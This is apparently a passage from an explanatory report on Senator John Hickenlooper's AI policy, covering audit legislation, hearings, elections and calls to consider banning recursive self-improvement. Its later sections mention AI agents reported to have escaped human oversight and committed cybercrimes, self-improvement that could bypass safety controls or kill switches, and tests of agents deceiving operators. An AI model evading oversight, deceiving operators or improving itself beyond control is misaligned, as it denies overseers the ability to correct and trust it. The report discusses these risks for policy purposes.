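The main practical objection was that nobody yet knew how to audit an AI system. The week of the Boulder speech, Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* reported that the four biggest accounting firms saw a business opportunity. But Nicola Morini Bianzino, global chief technology officer at EY, one of the four, doubted that an AI audit could end in a certificate. "I don't know technically how we would do that," he said. He expected something more like the risk management that banks do.

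Others in the field had similar doubts. Krishnan had told Hickenlooper months earlier that even red-teaming, one of the most common ways of testing AI, lacked a clear definition. Strayer had warned the subcommittee that regulation would not work without specific standards for measuring and evaluating models.

Supporters replied that the bill was meant to fill this gap. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, said it would speed up work on "a standardized methodology for evaluating AI systems." The text partly supports this, since NIST would have to define testing methods and recommend procedures for using them. But the bill mostly directs NIST to find standards on which experts already agree and build on them. It provides no money for research, and a one-year deadline for guidelines will not produce a test for a danger that nobody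 knows how to test for.

The objection is much weaker against more modest audits. An outsider does not need a complete science of AI safety to check whether a company ran the tests it described, left out bad results or trained a model on the data it named. KPMG, another big four firm, was already developing a service to confirm that datasets were accurate and met certain standards. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy argued that outsiders had no way to tell whether a company's evaluation was complete, accurate and honest.

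A dispute over an OpenAI study that same week showed the difficulty. The study, published on January 31, 2024, found little evidence that OpenAI's models raised the risk of biological weapons. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, called the paper misleading and pointed out that company white papers do not go through peer review. An auditor under the VET AI Act could have checked how OpenAI ran the study, with OpenAI's consent. Morini Bianzino's doubts still apply to the harder question of whether the study measured the danger properly.

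The lack of audit methods is also a reason to start with voluntary guidelines. If Congress had required audits in 2024, companies could have met the requirement with the cheapest check available, the outcome Hickenlooper had warned about. But the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Mandatory audits came under serious consideration only later.

### AI fraud and the end of the 2024 bill

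The Commerce Committee approved the VET AI Act on July 31, 2024, a week after its introduction, and ordered it "reported with amendments favorably," in the words of LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*. The committee then spent months preparing its formal report.

On November 19, two weeks after Republicans won control of the next Senate, Hickenlooper chaired a hearing on AI-enabled fraud. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025) lists four witnesses: Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports; Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that verifies images; and Dorota Mani, the mother of a deepfake pornography victim.

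Hickenlooper opened the hearing with an AI-generated picture of a young girl holding a dog after Hurricane Helene. His staff had needed to explain to him how to tell it was fake, and one clue was a slightly misshapen left hand. He described scammers who clone a relative's voice and use it to beg for ransom money, and he asked the witnesses to discuss how people could recognize deepfakes, how to teach the public to avoid scams, and what powers would deter the people behind them. IAPP's *Senate Commerce Committee ponders accountability for AI assisted scams* reported that the hearing also previewed how lawmakers might assign liability when someone uses AI for fraud.

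Blackburn cited FTC figures showing that scams had cost $10 billion over the previous 12 months, a rise of $1 billion. She blamed much of it on AI but gave no figure for AI's share.

States had begun passing their own laws on deepfakes, and Hickenlooper showed a map of them. He called the result a patchwork and said that industry needed predictability, so a consistent federal approach would be better. His opening statement also named five bipartisan bills that he wanted Congress to pass "in the coming weeks":

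- the VET AI Act
- the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which he had helped introduce after the 2023 hearings and which would require companies to be more open with consumers about AI
- the Future of AI Innovation Act, to encourage partnerships between government, companies and universities
- the COPIED Act, to stop people from tampering with labels that show where content came from
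- the Take It Down Act, to make it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent.

Cantwell formally reported the VET AI Act to the full Senate on December 18 (U.S. Senate, *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024), along with the research and accountability bill. That left about two weeks before the end of that Congress, when unfinished bills expire. The Senate did not vote on the VET AI Act, and Hickenlooper and Capito had to start again in July 2025.

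The U.S. Senate's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) keeps the committee's changes. In the original bill, NIST would have recommended qualifications for evaluators in its first guidelines. The new version leaves that entirely to the advisory committee, so companies could have guidelines for an audit more than a year before any official advice on whom to hire. It also raises the advisory committee's maximum size from 15 members to 20, including a seat for nonprofit groups that represent assurance professionals. NIST would have to review its guidelines at least every two years and publish them as a separate document. Companies' internal evaluations would no longer cover an AI system's harm to society, although outside evaluators could still look for it.

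## Re-election and a call for stronger AI rules, 2025–2026

When Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, Hickenlooper lost his subcommittee chairmanships and the power to call hearings. He stayed on the Commerce Committee, now chaired by Cruz, who had wanted Congress to pause before regulating AI. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the committee that year, Hickenlooper "had much to say about independent auditing and evaluations," IAPP reported. Altman suggested that industry could work out the right standards on its own. Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation," a bad sign for a bill that would mostly direct NIST to write them.

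### The VET AI Act under a Republican chair

Hickenlooper and Capito reintroduced the VET AI Act on July 31, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, joined as cosponsors on February 26, 2026, giving the bill two backers from each party (GovInfo, 2025).

It did not advance the bill. In 2024, under Cantwell, the committee had approved the first version within a week. LegiScan's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) showed the second version still in committee at the end of August 2026, 13 months after its introduction. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Hickenlooper will have to introduce it a third time.

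In the same period, he also reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with Cantwell, Young and Blackburn. The bill would give a firmer legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within NIST. His AI Workforce PREPARE Act is meant to show more clearly how AI is affecting jobs. In a letter on the same subject, published by his office, he argued that the government should be an "agile, objective, and reliable source of information" on changes in the labor market.

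### State AI laws

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, adopting an amendment by Cantwell and Blackburn. Hickenlooper voted for the amendment, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

Such a lopsided vote is weak evidence of what any one senator wants. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so even a senator who favored a single national law had reason to oppose it. Cantwell said the result would let Congress work on "a new federal framework," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Hickenlooper probably held a similar view, since he had complained in 2024 about a patchwork of state deepfake laws. He did not address the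 harder issue of whether a federal law should override stricter state ones in his November 2026 letter on AI.

By then, Cruz had said a federal standard would have to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. In a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation had also called for federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. The groups warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker national ones.

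Both sides can cite Colorado's experience. In 2024 the state passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, but in May 2026, before the law had taken effect, legislators replaced it with a weaker one. The House passed the replacement 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). The new law requires companies to notify consumers when they use AI in "consequential decisions," such as those about education, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026). "Everybody lost and everybody won," said Robert Rodriguez, its main sponsor.

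### The 2026 election

Hickenlooper had said in 2024 that his next Senate campaign would be his last. He was 74, and his opponent in the Democratic primary, state senator Julie Gonzales, was 43. Steamboat Pilot's *Colorado’s Democratic Senate primary centers on a key question* presented the race as a choice between experience and a new generation, and between a moderate and a progressive. Gonzales supported Medicare for All, a national ban on fracking and an end to the filibuster, the rule that lets a minority of senators block most bills. Hickenlooper preferred a public insurance option, did not think a fracking ban was the solution, and wanted unspecified changes to the filibuster.

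He won on June 30 by 472,870 votes to 422,488, or 52.8 percent to 47.2. That was close for a sitting senator who had raised $9.9 million by June 10, when Gonzales had raised less than $900,000. He had led by 32 points in a February poll, but by only seven in another in late May.

The general election was much easier. On November 3 Hickenlooper beat the Republican Mark Baisley, also a state senator, by 1,629,604 votes to 942,159, or 60.5 percent to 35. His margin was more than 25 points, up from about nine in 2020. Baisley had raised only $138,000 by mid-October.

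AI seems to have played a small part in the primary. When The Colorado Sun (2026) asked whether Congress should regulate it, Hickenlooper answered, "Yes, absolutely. The risk to children is unfathomable." He wanted technology companies to be liable if their AI products harmed children. This was firmer than his Boulder speech, where he had only questioned whether the law should shield AI companies, but he did not mention audits in the published answer. Gonzales said she was proud that Colorado had acted when Congress had not, though she too wanted a federal law to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Her priorities were preventing discrimination and planning for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Summit Daily's *Meet the Democratic candidates running to represent Colorado in the US Senate* asked both candidates five questions, none about AI or data centers, and neither candidate raised the subject.

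The issue was bigger nationally. In NBC exit polling, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). But the question combined AI with data centers, and 76 percent also opposed a new data center in their own community, so some of those voters may have been thinking more about power bills and land than about dangerous models.

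### Airplanes, nuclear weapons and data centers

On November 16 Hickenlooper spoke by video to a Fortune conference in Detroit. He wanted American frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, to be "the best in the world." He said it was good that the companies were pushing as fast as they could (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). He was also uncomfortable sharing American technology with China at any level.

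But he did not want everything the companies might build. "Maybe we don't need recursive learning, unlimited," he said. He apparently meant recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human direction. He said machines "reinventing themselves sometimes outside the fence line" of their intended domain should cause real concern.

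These two wishes partly conflict. AI companies already use their models to speed up their research, so a strict limit on the practice could slow the pace that Hickenlooper praised. A limit that applied only in the United States could also help Chinese competitors. The word "unlimited" suggests that he would accept some automated research, but it does not show how much.

Hickenlooper cited other dangerous technologies as precedents, saying "We regulate nuclear weapons" and "We have regulations before an airplane can go into service." The airplane is the more useful comparison because private companies build and sell airliners. A manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before a new design can carry passengers. A similar mandatory rule for AI would go far beyond the VET AI Act, which is voluntary. Hickenlooper did not propose such a rule, saying only that the country needed to look at some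 "fundamental safeguards and guardrails."

The comparison with airplanes also fails for the danger that worried him most, an AI system that improves itself. An airplane is mainly a risk to the public once it flies, so approval before it enters service comes early enough. A self-improving AI system could become dangerous inside the company, before there is a product to approve.

Hickenlooper supported the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up approvals for energy projects and make data centers pay for the grid upgrades built to serve them. He said the cost of new power lines and substations "will be completely borne by the ..." He also wanted data centers to guarantee in advance that they would not bring loud noise, hazards or nuisances to their neighbors. The Senate had voted 73–25 the week before to begin debate, and President Trump had endorsed the bill. Hickenlooper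 called it a compromise that would treat wind and solar power the same as natural gas, and added, "I wish we could go further."

### The November 19 letter

Three days later, Hickenlooper wrote to Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. Schumer had led the Senate Democrats for years. Hickenlooper's office published the letter. In it, he said the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI and that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election to deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety.

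In the letter, Hickenlooper described young people losing entry-level jobs, families facing higher energy bills, and farmers worried that data centers would drain scarce water. He also listed war, blackouts, acts of terror and extreme inequality among the dangers. He said AI could help produce breakthroughs in medicine and agriculture, but his tone was more alarmed than it had been in Detroit.

He wanted the next majority leader to have a plan ready on the first day. It should:

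- support "a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem"
- reduce national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological threats
- set clear rules to hold AI companies accountable.

He also wanted Congress to examine how to promote competition and open-source AI, and to "consider banning" recursive self-improvement to keep AI systems from advancing beyond human control. He suggested considering a select committee devoted solely to AI, alongside the permanent committees.

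The possible ban was the biggest change. In 2024 he had wanted outsiders to check companies' claims about their systems, but neither the "trust, but verify" framework nor the VET AI Act would have forbidden a way of developing AI. In Detroit he had doubted the need for unlimited self-improvement, and now he was asking Congress to consider prohibiting it. But he did not define self-improvement. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would stop work that companies already do every day, while one that applied only when no human was involved might be easy to avoid by having an employee approve each step.

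Other Democrats had proposed narrower rules. Cantwell's framework for AI legislation, published on October 7, would make companies report "unsafe recursive self-improvement," in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. It would also bring closer oversight of systems whose self-improvement might bypass safety controls, according to Roll Call. Van Hollen wanted to prohibit self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human controls such as kill switches. His ban would require someone to predict which systems could escape control, which is difficult to test.

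### Van Hollen, Schumer and the select committee

Van Hollen replied to Hickenlooper in a letter he also posted online. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that he promised to move bipartisan bills on AI safety, affordability and national security, set up a bipartisan joint committee of the House and Senate, and strengthen oversight by existing committees. He wanted mandatory, independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and liability for developers whose products cause harm. He also called for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once gave Congress its own technical advice.

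Schumer's response was less specific. A spokesperson told Newsweek that he had been working for months with incoming committee chairs and other Democrats on an AI agenda to "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation on the risks to national security, workers and consumers, but the published statement does not mention a new committee or mandatory evaluation.

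In September Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had already asked Senate leaders for a select committee with subpoena power, bipartisan leadership and a duty to recommend legislation, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. IAPP reported that House Democrats were preparing their own committee. Hickenlooper's proposal was vaguer about the committee's powers and more openly partisan in purpose. He wrote that it would shine a "constant spotlight" on AI and position Democrats as the party that Americans trust on the subject. That aim is unlikely to attract the Republican votes that most AI bills will need.

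Supporters of a joint committee can point out that AI affects the work of every permanent committee, and that a single panel would keep the two chambers from duplicating each other's work. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, based its case in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* on the danger of automated AI research, which it considered urgent enough to call for decisive action by Congress.

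The main drawback of a new committee is delay. Leaders would have to agree on its powers, choose its members and hire staff, while Commerce already has members who have worked on AI for years. Select and joint committees usually cannot send bills to the floor unless Congress gives them that power, so any legislation they recommended might still have to go through Commerce. Hickenlooper said his committee would complement the existing ones, which makes sense if its job is to investigate and hold hearings, but it would be a poor substitute for bills that are nearly ready.

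Hickok and Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, cared more about openness. They criticized Schumer for holding nine closed-door AI forums when he was last majority leader, and argued that the secrecy helped to defeat legislation. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Public hearings are worth having but may not be enough. Hickenlooper held public hearings in 2023 and 2024, and the VET AI Act still never reached a vote.

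On December 1, Schumer beat Van Hollen 38 to 12 in the leadership contest, according to *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026). The ballot was private, and Hickenlooper had not endorsed either man in his letter. Schumer had made fewer specific promises on AI than Van Hollen.

### Voluntary or mandatory audits

By the fall of 2026, the case for mandatory audits was much stronger than when Hickenlooper first proposed his bill. ARI and its allies cited incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes. They welcomed the companies' new commitments to transparency but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." They concluded that "auditing of AI models must be both mandatory and conducted independently."

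Cantwell's framework shows how this might work. NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies complied. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that government experts might be best at testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers might have more expertise in testing whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. The framework leaves penalties to later negotiations, though the aide said they could be civil or criminal.

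This would fill the largest gap in Hickenlooper's 2024 proposal, which gave auditors few AI rules to check companies against. It was also a change for Cantwell, who had co-sponsored a bill by Young for voluntary testing standards earlier in 2026.

One remaining argument for voluntary guidelines is that testing methods are still weak. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) called effective assessment "an open technical and policy challenge" and found little agreement on the key risks. A mandatory audit built on a bad test could give the public false confidence. That is a good reason to be careful about what passing an audit means, but companies could still be required to let outsiders see their test results and to report their failures.

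The other argument is political. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Many Republicans, like the White House, preferred voluntary standards. But Cruz had said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, and he was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and majority leader John Thune on a bill about biological and nuclear threats, according to Semafor. By September 29, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. The VET AI Act, by contrast, already has two Republican supporters.

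The bill would also be slow. Even if it became law in January 2027, the official advice on evaluators' qualifications might not arrive until about April 2029, which fits poorly with Hickenlooper's demand for a plan on day one. Parts of the bill, such as its definition of an independent evaluator, could still be used in a mandatory system, but Congress would have to require audits and add a penalty for refusing them.

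Hickenlooper has not publicly gone that far. In the November letter he asked Congress to "support" third-party evaluation, which could mean funding, guidelines or a legal requirement. His call for "clear rules of the road" suggests he wants binding law, as did his 2024 speech. His position on audits has therefore hardly changed since 2024, and Van Hollen and Cantwell now go further than he does. His position on self-improving AI has changed much more, and he now thinks Congress should consider banning it.
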